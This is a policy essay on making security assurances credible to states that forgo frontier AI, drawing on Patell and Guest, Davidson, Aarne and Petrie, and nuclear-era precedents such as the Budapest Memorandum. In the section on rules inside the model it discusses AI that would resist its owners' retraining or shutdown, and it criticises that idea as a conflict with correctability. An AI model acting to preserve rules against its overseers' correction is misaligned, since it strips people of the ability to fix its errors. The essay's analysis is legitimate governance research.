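America's NATO allies have never expected its gain from betraying them to keep growing, let alone double every year. Its lead over them was close to its peak in 1949, because much of Western Europe was still rebuilding, and the Europeans recovered over the following decades. In the example above, the gain stayed near 4.

The Greenland dispute shows that the gain can still jump when a new president wants something that earlier presidents did not. But the next president may not want it either, whereas a change in the balance of power is harder to reverse through an election.

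NATO once had to bind a growing power. West Germany joined in 1955, ten years after the war, with a fast-growing economy. As part of the settlement, it renounced the manufacture of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on its territory and placed its combat forces under NATO command, while allied troops remained on its soil. These arrangements meant that its neighbors did not have to rely on its word alone. This is an encouraging precedent for the more intrusive AI proposals, but West Germany had a much stronger ally that could hold it to the settlement, and no state is strong enough to do the same to the leading AI powers.

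### How a leading power might show restraint

In the extreme case, AI would give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its adversaries that it would not use such an advantage to threaten another state's survival, which they call "trampling". They identify two obstacles to making that promise credible.

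The power-shift problem is that today's evidence and penalties may mean little in the future the promise covers. A country's good behavior while others can punish it doesn't show how it will behave when they can't. A fine that looks enormous now might be trivial for a country whose economy AI has made many times larger.

The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions change. The standard models use a fixed "type" for how much a state would want to exploit an advantage, but elections replace leaders, and leaders may become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance. NATO has faced this problem with every change of American president, but never during a large shift in power.

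States usually try to prove their intentions with costly signals, which are actions too burdensome for an insincere state to copy. Patell and Guest consider four kinds, which differ in when the state bears the burden and whether that burden depends on its later conduct.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Weakness as a sign of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public vow to respect other states' sovereignty | The penalty may be small compared with the gain |
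| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money on mobilizing troops | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay this too |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping the promise | A deposit with a third party | The deposit may be too small |

Tying hands depends on an audience that will punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Governments normally punish each other in later dealings, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need those dealings. It would still have some reason to keep its promise, since ruling a hostile world may be less attractive than prospering in a friendly one, but Patell and Guest think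 this incentive is probably too weak.

In their formal model, a state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The state sends a signal of size *m*, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose *c*. If there is no war, the first state acquires the advantage and decides whether to use it. Using it would be worth *V* to an aggressive state. With tied hands, an aggressive state holds back only if *m* is at least as large as *V*, which is the same comparison as the one between the 10 and the 4 above.

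Both types of state send the same signal in this solution, so the rival never learns which type it faces. The rival is safe only because even an aggressive state no longer gains from betrayal. The rival can use the signal to tell the types apart only in special cases, such as when an aggressive state would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

Sunk and installment costs fail as assurances because they don't change what the state will want to do later. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, since it expects to dominate afterward. Any cost large enough to deter an aggressive state from signaling restraint would therefore deter a restrained state too.

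The United States helped show its NATO allies that it would fight for them by keeping troops and bases in Europe, which were expensive and exposed Americans to any attack. A guarantor that copied this spending would do little to show that it will refrain from harming the state it protects.

Patell and Guest suggest adding to these signals by changing American institutions. Presidents could appoint officials with records of restraint, the government could publish rules for its own use of AI, and Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to use force. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress, which never became law, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled attack could fall outside those terms because it might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

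Covert action is a larger gap. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can limit notice to eight senior members of Congress. The president can keep the full committees uninformed beyond 180 days by stating that those circumstances continue. This exception matters particularly to a forgoing state because a secret operation is one of the likelier ways for a guarantor to break its promise.

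### What changes for forgoing states

In one respect, a growing AI power can bind itself more easily to a friendly middle power than to an adversary. Breaking a public promise to a friend carries a larger domestic penalty, because many American voters would mind if their government betrayed Japan or Canada, while they might not mind if it betrayed an adversary.

It is harder in another respect. Patell and Guest calculate how much risk a rival will tolerate before it prefers war. If *p* is the chance that a restrained guarantor turns aggressive, *L* is the rival's loss from being trampled, and *c* is its loss from a war, the rival holds back only if *p* is at most *c*/*L*. If being trampled is ten times as bad as a war, the rival tolerates a risk of up to 10 percent.

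A middle power faces a less drastic choice because it can decline to sign. Suppose that declining would do it a tenth of the harm that a war would. The same formula gives a limit of 1 percent. Reassurance strong enough to prevent a war may therefore be far too weak to persuade a middle power to sign. The limit applies only to the danger that signing adds, which is small for a country with no prospect of building frontier AI anyway.

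### Rules inside the model

Signals leave the guarantor able to break its promise. What Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee would make breaking that promise extremely difficult or impossible. A guarantor could ensure that its AI systems lack certain capabilities, such as the ability to carry out devastating cyberattacks, or that they refuse to use them even when an operator orders them to.

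In a modest version, developers would write respect for other states' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how they intend their AI systems to behave. This would take little effort and could begin soon. A government could add public procedures for changing the rule and audits to check whether anyone had removed it, so that removing it would at least attract attention.

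A specification describes what a developer wants, but training doesn't always produce it. Users have often gotten models to do things their developers meant to prevent. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can also undo at low cost much of its training to refuse. The guarantor holds the weights of its own models, so it could privately remove the rule and leave the public specification unchanged.

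A state that forgoes its own advanced AI would also need to know that the United States had no other, unrestricted model. Proving this might require tracking large amounts of American computing power to rule out secret data centers. Even a model that stayed within its restrictions could help scientists invent something that soldiers later use without the model's help. Forbidding all such research would mean giving up many of AI's benefits.

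AI already helps to build its successors, so a model that refuses to attack other countries might help to create one that doesn't refuse. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, mentions a rule that would require a model to block attempts to build a new AI without the safeguard, but he notes that the United States may be reluctant to restrict itself that much.

Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, goes further in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly. Davidson wants middle powers to use their influence early, so that when American companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, it will refuse to attack those countries or interfere with their sovereignty. His optimistic argument is that the United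 States could still grow as rich as it liked and would give up only the option of controlling other countries, which he doesn't regard as an important American goal.

He acknowledges that, in the pessimistic case, the rule would bind only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or destroy the data centers that run it. The country would in effect have permanently handed military and political power to a machine. Checking the arrangement would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than testing a technical property.

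The binding would also conflict with AI safety. People often need to correct an AI system because its goals have turned out wrong, and Patell and Guest point out that a system that preserves a rule against its owners' wishes could preserve a bad rule too. A guarantor that can easily correct its AI can also easily remove the promise. A forgoing state should therefore treat a rule in a model specification as a useful source of warning, since its removal may become known, but should not rely on it to keep the guarantor from breaking the promise.

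### Guarantees in the chips

Another approach is to build the restriction into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with an added processor that could prove to outsiders how the chip has been used, or block uses that break agreed rules. Those rules would still apply if the chip were smuggled abroad.

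Aarne and Petrie distinguish two guarantees that states might want. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leading state may pull ahead but promises that its AI will not threaten other states' sovereignty. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, no state may pull too far ahead, for example because all accept limits on computing power or share access to the best models.

A sovereignty guarantee could be a promise not to develop technology that would defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. That would help France, which has nuclear weapons, and countries under someone else's nuclear umbrella, but not a middle power with neither protection. A broader promise would rule out deploying any powerful non-nuclear offensive weapons. Aarne and Petrie imagine drones whose AI would refuse to take part in an attack, though they call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. Patell and Guest discuss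 a related idea called active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. These would reassure others only if they made up a large enough share of the arsenal and neither side could fool them about who had attacked first.

The hardware itself may be untrustworthy, because a chip's designer could hide a flaw in it. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. One of their remedies is to fit each chip with two security processors, made by rival blocs, so that the chip locks if the processors' outputs differ. A country outside both blocs could then trust the chip as long as it trusted the blocs not to collude.

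Factories would need watching too. If inspectors thoroughly tested one device in every thousand, they would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Other checks could raise that chance. But chips without the mechanism would remain in use, and Patell and Guest note that the technology might take several years to develop.

Timing may be the worst problem for a state that gives up frontier AI. If it accepts a sovereignty guarantee now, the guarantor can keep advancing under rules that cover only the technologies people can foresee today. When an unforeseen one appears, the state will have to negotiate a new rule from a much weaker position. Aarne and Petrie conclude that lagging states may prefer to press early for a balance of power, while leading states would much rather offer sovereignty. A state that accepts the guarantee is therefore taking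 the deal the leader prefers, and should demand major concessions in exchange.

### Deposits and automatic penalties

A guarantor that places money or other assets in escrow with an independent third party has something definite to lose, because it gets them back only if it keeps its promise. Escrow doesn't depend on angry voters or on foreign governments that may have lost their influence. For this reason, Patell and Guest rank such reducible costs among the more promising signals.

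The first difficulty is deciding when to return the deposit. If it is returned on a fixed date, the guarantor can wait until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest using computing power instead of cash. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and keep using them remotely. The chips could then stay there indefinitely as the deposit, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

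The size of the deposit is another problem. Given the doubling in the earlier example, a deposit that matches the gain at signing will be far too small a few years later. It could increase over time, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artifacts, but a president seems unlikely to give up world domination to get them back. Chips are more plausible, particularly if the guarantor must keep a fixed share of its growing stock abroad, since the penalty would then grow with its AI.

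A guarantor strong enough to overpower a country might also be strong enough to take back the chips it deposited with a host. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it saw an attack, which would force the guarantor to strike two places at once. But the host would have to notice the attack and be willing to anger the guarantor.

Automatic degradation would remove the host from the process. If sensors detected that the guarantor had struck first, a mechanism would lock or destroy some of the guarantor's assets, for example by cutting power to military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A false alarm or evidence forged by an enemy could set off the mechanism. Patell and Guest think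 the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today, and they don't claim that it should.

### Kill switches in allied hands

Davidson proposes a more direct penalty. Middle powers allied with the United States supply chips and chip-making equipment that American AI companies need, and in return they could demand continued access to frontier models. They might still worry that the United States would break off the deal once it no longer needed them. At a late stage, they could also demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centers if the United States withdrew access.

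Davidson credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, explains the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the agreement collapsed, each side would be able to destroy the data centers the other had built since signing. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's data centers, or the data centers could be built in third countries. The Americans might build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, so that an attack would not mean bombing a rival's homeland.

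The kill switch has an advantage over a fixed penalty because a guarantor has more to lose as it comes to depend more on its data centers. What it loses by breaking the promise could therefore grow as fast as what it gains. In the opening example, the 10 would double too.

The threat has to be believable, though. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises three doubts about the version for the United States and China. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then a very fast intelligence explosion could be over or the violator could have copied its best models elsewhere. Destroying the data centers might also take too long, and the violator might already have disabled the shutdown mechanism. Finally, the other side might decide not to act, because under the plan it would lose its own data centers if it destroyed the violator's.

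An ally with a kill switch would be in a still weaker position. If the United States cut off South Korea's access to frontier AI, destroying American data centers would not restore it. South Korea would be attacking its main military protector and inviting retaliation. Both governments would know this in advance, so the threat would be hard to believe. It would be even less believable against small violations, such as supplying an older model, because the response would be so disproportionate.

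One suggested way to overcome hesitation is to let highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. This makes the threat more believable but leaves nobody to stop it after a mistake. Aarne and Petrie describe a more measured alternative, an operating license that would let each bloc disable much of the others' computing power. If allies could withhold renewal for a small share of the chips at a time, they could answer a minor violation with a small and reversible penalty.

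It's also hard to see why the guarantor would agree. A comment in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that Plan A would put each country's economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. American leaders might find allies less alarming than China, but every additional holder of a switch gives a hostile power another chance to steal one. Davidson answers that middle powers can bargain with what they supply, and could threaten to supply China instead. He admits that this threat is far outside current politics. It would also weaken as the United States pulled ahead, which is why he wants middle powers to start pressing now.

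Without switches or something like them, a great power that breaks an agreement mainly risks its reputation. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) concludes this about a possible agreement between China and NATO members. A good reputation is worth more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, which Finke considers uncertain.

### If the advantage is doubtful or temporary

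All these weaknesses look worst if a decisive strategic advantage is certain, permanent and in the hands of a state that wants to use it. Patell and Guest's best reply is that the real situation is probably less severe. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will acquire it, or that the United States would use it to trample others. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 30 percent, 50 percent and 20 percent, with each estimate assuming the previous condition is met. It would then put the chance of all three at 3 percent.

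That is well below the 10 percent limit in the earlier example of a rival considering war, but above the 1 percent limit for the middle power deciding whether to sign. Measures that cut the danger by two-thirds would bring it down to 1 percent. A public promise, a rule in the model specification and a stock of chips abroad might be enough together, even though each is weak alone.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI would give any state a decisive advantage. Delaney points out that even a superintelligent attacker would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before its owner could respond, and dozens of warheads might survive. Even a state with a decisive advantage might lose more than it gained from conquest, because it would give up trade and divert resources from its own growth. Still, governments act on their expectations, right or wrong, and he gives about a 70 percent probability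 that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

The lead may also be short. Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of China's. If China caught up, the United States would again have a strong competitor and more reason to treat its partners well. Patell and Guest therefore argue that a promise may need to last only until the strategic situation changes.

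The reply is weaker for a forgoing state than for China. To coerce a middle power, the guarantor needs an advantage only over that country, which may have no nuclear weapons and has agreed not to catch up in AI. A lead that is temporary against China could therefore last much longer against the forgoing state. China's recovery would help that state mainly by giving it another possible partner, which is useful only if the state is free to change sides.

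A short promise is still easier to secure than a permanent one. Davidson suggests that superintelligence might refuse, for an initial two years, to help the United States crush a middle power, which would be long enough to get through the fastest period of software progress. After that, he expects the middle powers' place in the chip supply chain to give them more influence again. In the opening example, a penalty just above 16 would cover those two years, but ten years would require one above 4,000. The protected state would then have to negotiate again, and its terms would depend on whether it still had something the guarantor needed.

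## Promises to states outside the alliance

NATO's pledge covers states that have ratified the same treaty and plan, train and station forces together. Many states that an AI assurance would have to cover have no such ties to the guarantor. India and Indonesia avoid military alliances, and China is a rival of the most likely guarantor.

### What an alliance adds to a promise

Ratification commits people besides the leader who signs. The US Senate approved the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949 by 82 votes to 13, after a public debate about what the country was taking on. A promise that a president makes alone is easier for the next president to drop.

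When a guarantor plans and trains with the state it protects, the two settle in advance what help the guarantor would give. Help can then arrive sooner, and the protected state can check that the promised units exist. In Locked Shields, an annual exercise run from Estonia, national teams practice defending computer networks against a simulated attack. States outside NATO also take part, so a guarantor could fairly easily extend joint planning and training to non-allies.

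Stationing troops in another country makes it harder for the guarantor to stay out of a war there. The battlegroups that NATO has kept in the Baltic states and Poland since 2017 are too small to stop a Russian army, but an invader would have to kill soldiers from several countries to get past them. AI systems guarding a foreign network would not have this effect, because voters would not mourn their loss as they would mourn soldiers.

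Some statistical evidence suggests that such ties matter. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Narang, 2014) examined defense pacts from 1950 to 2001 between nuclear powers and states without nuclear weapons. Where a pact defined its obligations more precisely and had stronger joint military institutions, the protected state spent less on defense and was less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Narang argues that such pacts signal a serious commitment because they take substantial resources to negotiate and run. But guarantors may also build the closest institutions with the states they already intend to defend. In that case, adding the same institutions to a half-hearted promise would achieve less than the correlation suggests.

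Informal ties also affect whether a state will defend another. Signorino and Tarar (2006) modeled crises in which a state had to decide whether to fight for another under threat. Arms transfers, trade, nuclear weapons and the immediate balance of forces all influenced the decision, and democracies were more likely to fight. The United States has close defense ties with Israel and Taiwan but, as the Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* notes, no formal commitment to defend either. A middle power without a treaty might therefore still expect help if the guarantor had enough at stake there. Without such ties, it could rely only on the guarantor's word and the guarantor's concern for its own reputation.

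Finland and Sweden had been NATO partners since 1994 and had trained with its forces for decades, but both applied for membership within three months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine was also a partner, and NATO members sent it weapons and money but no troops to fight. NATO has never extended its promise of collective defense to outsiders, so it offers little guidance on how to make such a promise work.

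### What the nuclear powers offered everyone else

Nuclear arms control is a closer precedent than collective cyber defense. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, asked states inside and outside alliances to renounce a powerful technology. Some wanted protection in return, and the main response was the UN Security Council's *Resolution 255* (1968).

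In Resolution 255 (1968), the UN Security Council recognized that nuclear aggression, or the threat of it, against a state without nuclear weapons would require the Council, and "above all" its nuclear-armed permanent members, to act immediately under the UN Charter. The Council also welcomed "the intention expressed by certain States", namely the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, to provide or support immediate assistance to any non-nuclear NPT member that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. It reaffirmed the right of individual and collective self-defense.

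This was a positive assurance, but a weak one. It covered only nuclear attacks and threats, did not specify what assistance would be given, and added little to the Charter. Each of the five permanent members can also veto Council action, so the Council could do nothing if the attacker was a permanent member or was backed by one.

India had particular reason to doubt the offer. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a nuclear weapon two years later. In 1968 the government in Taiwan still held China's seat on the Council, but Beijing took over the seat and its veto in 1971. The resolution passed by ten votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining. France already had nuclear weapons, but the abstainers also included several of the states it was most important to convince. India and Pakistan later built nuclear weapons, and Brazil had a weapons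 program for a time.

Resolution 984, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 1995, went further. A conference was about to decide whether to extend the NPT, and the nuclear powers wanted its support. The Council took note of negative assurances from all five recognized nuclear powers, which said they would not use nuclear weapons against NPT members that had none. China's assurance was unconditional, but the other four made an exception for a state that attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear power.

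Under the 1995 resolution, the nuclear-armed permanent members would also bring a nuclear attack to the Council's attention immediately. The resolution invited states to give the victim technical, medical, scientific or humanitarian help, and mentioned compensation from the aggressor. But any permanent member could still veto the Council's response.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members of the UN Security Council, so an AI assurance that relied on the Council would let either of them veto help against itself. NATO's consensus rule also gives every member a veto, but Russia is not a member and so cannot block NATO's help against it.

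### What Budapest promised

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, although Moscow kept operational control of the weapons. Ukraine wanted a security guarantee in return for giving them up. American lawyers took "guarantee" to imply military help, so they insisted on "assurance", which they considered a weaker commitment. They had this interpretation entered in the negotiating record, though the Russian and Ukrainian texts use the word for "guarantee".

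Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the six-point *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* in Budapest on 5 December 1994.

| Point | What Russia, Britain and the United States promised | Kind of promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Negative | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more regions in 2022 |
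| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defense or as the UN Charter allows | Negative | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022 |
| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to make Ukraine serve their interests | Negative | Russia held up Ukrainian exports in 2013 as Ukraine prepared to sign an agreement with the European Union |
| 4 | To seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine suffered aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used" | Positive | Russia made nuclear threats after the 2022 invasion and could veto any Council action |
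| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members without them, with an exception like the one in the 1995 statements | Negative | Russia attacked with conventional weapons |
| 6 | To consult if questions arose about these commitments (Ukraine promised this too) | Procedural | Russia's foreign minister did not join talks in Paris in March 2014 |

Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but in February 2014 soldiers without insignia seized airports and other sites across Crimea. Russia at first denied involvement, and in March it annexed the peninsula. It then backed an armed separatist movement in eastern Ukraine, and on 24 February 2022 it attacked the country on several fronts.

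In the Budapest Memorandum, Britain and the United States promised not to attack Ukraine and to go to the UN Security Council if it faced nuclear aggression or the threat of it, but they did not promise to fight for it. Russia vetoed a draft Council resolution on Crimea in March 2014 and another deploring its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions and sent military and financial aid, but ruled out direct intervention. The memorandum required much less than this, so they were free to decide how much help to give.

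Russia's leaders denied breaking their word. President Putin argued in March 2014 that a revolution had produced a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. Two years later the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, claimed that the memorandum contained only a promise not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Its first three points plainly contradict this, but no court or neutral body had the power both to decide the matter and to enforce its decision.

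More formal language would probably not have helped. Russia and Ukraine had also signed a friendship treaty in 1997 that recognized their borders as inviolable, and it was in force when Russia annexed Crimea. Ukraine needed a way to deter Russian aggression, which a stronger legal text would not have provided by itself.

Belarus, which received the same assurances as Ukraine, complained in 2013 that American sanctions amounted to the economic coercion that the United States had renounced in the memorandum. The American government replied that the sanctions targeted human rights abuses and that the memorandum was not legally binding. Even if the sanctions were justified, the guarantor was interpreting its own promise. A forgoing state would face this problem whenever its guarantor restricted access to an AI model and called the restriction a safety measure.

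Kazakhstan received similar assurances on the same day as Ukraine, and no guarantor has invaded it, so Budapest doesn't prove that every such promise fails. Russia also had a territorial interest in Ukraine that neither leading AI power has in most middle powers. Ukraine did receive some lasting benefits that Russia couldn't take back by changing its policy in 2014, including debt relief, fuel for its nuclear power stations and American money for dismantling weapons. A forgoing state would therefore be wise to ask for as much as possible at signing, to minimize its reliance on later protection.

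### How often states keep alliance promises

Selected examples of broken promises don't show how often states keep them. Early counts suggested that allies honored their commitments in only about a quarter of cases. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell suspected that these counts were too crude. Many treaties apply only against a named enemy or in a particular region, and many don't require anyone to fight. If a treaty promises help only against Germany, a partner that stays out of a war with Spain hasn't broken it. After checking what each treaty required, they found that alliances were reliable 74.5 percent of the time.

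Later work has lowered that figure. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), using updated data and different coding rules, estimate that states honored about two-thirds of the alliances triggered by war over the past two centuries. A 2023 report from FFI, Norway's defense research establishment, describes recent studies as finding a low rate of fulfillment. The results depend heavily on what researchers count as an obligation and what they count as fulfilling it.

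These rates also cover only the promises that were tested by war. Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 80 of them, the ally would certainly help, and in the other 20, it would help half the time. Attackers tend to avoid the firm alliances, so they test 4 of those and 10 of the doubtful ones. Allies help in all 4 firm cases and 5 of the doubtful ones, so the observed rate is 9 out of 14, or 64 percent. If all 100 alliances had been tested, the rate would have been 90 percent. The historical average may therefore make alliances look less reliable than they are.

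This is encouraging for NATO, but it doesn't transfer easily to an AI assurance because the samples consist of alliances, whose members usually shared interests before they signed. A promise made to a non-aligned state to secure its restraint starts without those shared interests.

Judged only by their exact obligations, Britain and the United States would probably count as having kept their promises in the Budapest Memorandum, because they never promised to send troops. A guarantor can therefore have a perfect record by promising very little. A state considering an AI assurance needs to know how often victims got the help they needed, which none of these percentages measures.

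In *A Winning Proposition?*, Long follows Leeds in arguing that a state's decision to honor or violate an alliance depends on what has changed over time. If so, a long record of kept promises is a less reliable guide to what a guarantor will do when its power is growing rapidly.

### Whether guarantees persuade states to forgo weapons

An AI assurance is also meant to persuade its recipient not to build something. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) tested whether nuclear guarantees have had this effect. They combined a statistical comparison of many states with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concluded that guarantees significantly reduce a recipient's tendency to proliferate.

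Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, report that security guarantees were linked with a lower chance of a state exploring a nuclear option, pursuing weapons and acquiring them. Bleek and Lorber had improved the data and examined why earlier studies disagreed. Narang's review of the literature describes two studies that linked defense pacts with a lower chance of acquiring nuclear weapons but found no statistically significant link with pursuing them. Two others found that states with a guarantee were *more* likely to start a program or acquire a weapon. One possible reason is that states with dangerous neighbors seek both protection and nuclear weapons.

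In South Korea's case, reassurance is hard to separate from pressure. The United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country in 1971, and doubts about the American guarantee encouraged South Korea to begin secret work toward a nuclear weapon. American officials then threatened the wider relationship and helped to stop South Korea's purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea's dependence on the United States helped to end the program. Narang treats South Korea and Taiwan as allies that American protection kept from pursuing nuclear weapons, but Taiwan also had a secret program that the United States helped to stop.

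The United States had leverage over South Korea because it could threaten to withdraw its protection. According to a War on the Rocks commentary on allied proliferation, states that seek their own arsenals still risk an explicit end to American protection or assurances. India has no such protection to lose. If such threats account for much of the effect that Bleek and Lorber found, the effect will be smaller for non-allies.

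Guarantors also seem to build military ties mainly for military reasons. Gartzke and Kroenig describe research on why nuclear powers have stationed nuclear weapons abroad. These deployments are consistent with trying to protect allies and extend the weapons' range, but not with trying to stop the host from building its own. A leading AI power may be unwilling to station forces or build joint institutions just to reward a non-ally for restraint.

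### An ally, a non-aligned state and a rival

Japan already has a defense treaty with the United States and hosts American troops. In 2019 the two governments agreed that a cyberattack could, in some circumstances, amount to an armed attack under that treaty. They could agree the same for AI-enabled attacks, much as NATO extended its pledge by declaration. The existing bases, plans and trade would then support the new promise.

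The drawback is that Japan would rely even more on a guarantor it may already doubt. Dalton (2026) finds that many of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons today are under the American nuclear umbrella, and names Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea among those with some public debate about seeking them. Their governments have treaties and long experience of American protection, but these haven't ended the debate.

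India has no alliance treaty, and signing one would end the non-alignment it wants to preserve. In 1967 it sent an envoy to Moscow and Washington to seek joint protection against China's nuclear weapons, but it did not get it. A more suitable precedent is the Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed the same year, in which Latin American states agreed to keep their region free of nuclear weapons. All 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. In a protocol to the treaty, the five recognized nuclear powers legally committed not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.

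India could seek negative assurances, or promises not to use AI against it, from both the United States and China without joining either side. Nuclear powers have kept their promises not to use nuclear weapons against Latin American states, though perhaps because they had little reason to break them. AI-enabled spying and economic pressure would be more tempting, and India would still lack a protector if either power broke its word.

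An ally and a non-aligned state could gain equally little from a positive assurance, for different reasons. In the earlier example, the annual risk of attack by outsiders is 6 percent. Suppose Japan's existing treaty already cuts this to 3 percent, and an AI assurance removes a third of what remains. Japan's risk then falls by 1 percentage point. India, which is non-aligned, still faces the full 6 percent. A reliable promise would cut India's risk by 3 points, but if attackers discount the promise so that it has only a third of that effect, India's risk also falls by 1 point. Neither country should sign if forgoing frontier AI adds more than 1 point to the risk from the guarantor.

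China would probably not value an American promise of protection, since the United States is the power whose AI it has most reason to fear. It might want a negative assurance, meaning a promise that the United States would not use AI against it, but it is unlikely to give up frontier AI to get one. The Soviet Union faced a comparable offer in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

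If that reading is right, a rival will accept limits that bind both sides but won't agree to stay behind in AI in exchange for a security assurance. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore be a form of arms control, and couldn't simply copy the assurance offered to Japan or India.

### Two guarantors against each other

If the United States and China both offered assurances, they might each promise to protect the same state from the other, or gather separate groups of client states.

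In 1839 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's independence and neutrality. Germany, which had inherited Prussia's obligation, invaded in August 1914, and Britain entered the war after Germany ignored a British demand to withdraw. Britain's intervention against a fellow guarantor did not save Belgium from four years of occupation, and it helped to widen the war.

Separate groups of clients create other dangers. Benson (2013) describes research on how alliances can embolden leaders, who take more risks because an ally will share the burden of a war. These leaders may then draw the ally into a conflict it wanted to avoid. In a dissertation on bilateral defense pacts since the Second World War, Leppo found that deeper alliances were associated with more conflict. The commitments may have encouraged risky behavior, or states may have formed deeper alliances because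 they expected conflict.

Uncertain attribution would make this worse for AI. Suppose a state that China protects suffers a damaging AI-enabled attack and blames a state that the United States protects. Both guarantors must decide whether to respond before anyone is sure who was responsible. A third party could stage such an attack to set them against each other. The risk of a confrontation also grows with the number of protected states. If each state independently had a 1 percent chance a year of an incident serious enough to start one, the chance of at least one such incident a year would be about 5 percent with five protected states and about 18 percent with 20.

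The historical record is more reassuring than this arithmetic. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) doubts that alliances often drag the United States into wars, even though it has signed defense pacts with more than 60 countries. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact faced each other for 36 years without going to war. A guarantor can also decline to rescue a client without losing the trust of all the others. In *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, Henry argues that allies may even welcome such disloyalty if they fear escalation more than abandonment. This is less reassuring for the abandoned client, and a non-ally would be an obvious candidate for abandonment.

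The guarantors could reduce the danger by limiting what they promise. Benson notes that leaders can avoid reckless partners or write treaties that try to deter attackers without emboldening the protected state. An AI assurance could exclude a client that attacked first, and it could promise only to help repair and defend networks. A guarantor could provide this help without identifying the attacker or retaliating. This promise would deter attackers less than a threat of retaliation, but a non-aligned state might find it easier to accept.

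### States that abstained without a guarantee

The nuclear record is a strong objection to the idea that states need security in return for restraint. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of the others have abstained without an American defense pact or any other nuclear protector. If the same were true of frontier AI, guarantors would not need to make promises.

Many of these states had no use for the bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) opens with a quotation from Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Brazil had a defense pact with the United States, but the reason he gave was the absence of threats.

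In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Monteiro and Debs find that only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees have decided that nuclear weapons are essential to their security. A guarantee can therefore matter a great deal to a few threatened states even if most others never need one. The fact that peaceful countries have forgone nuclear weapons without protection doesn't show that South Korea would have done the same.

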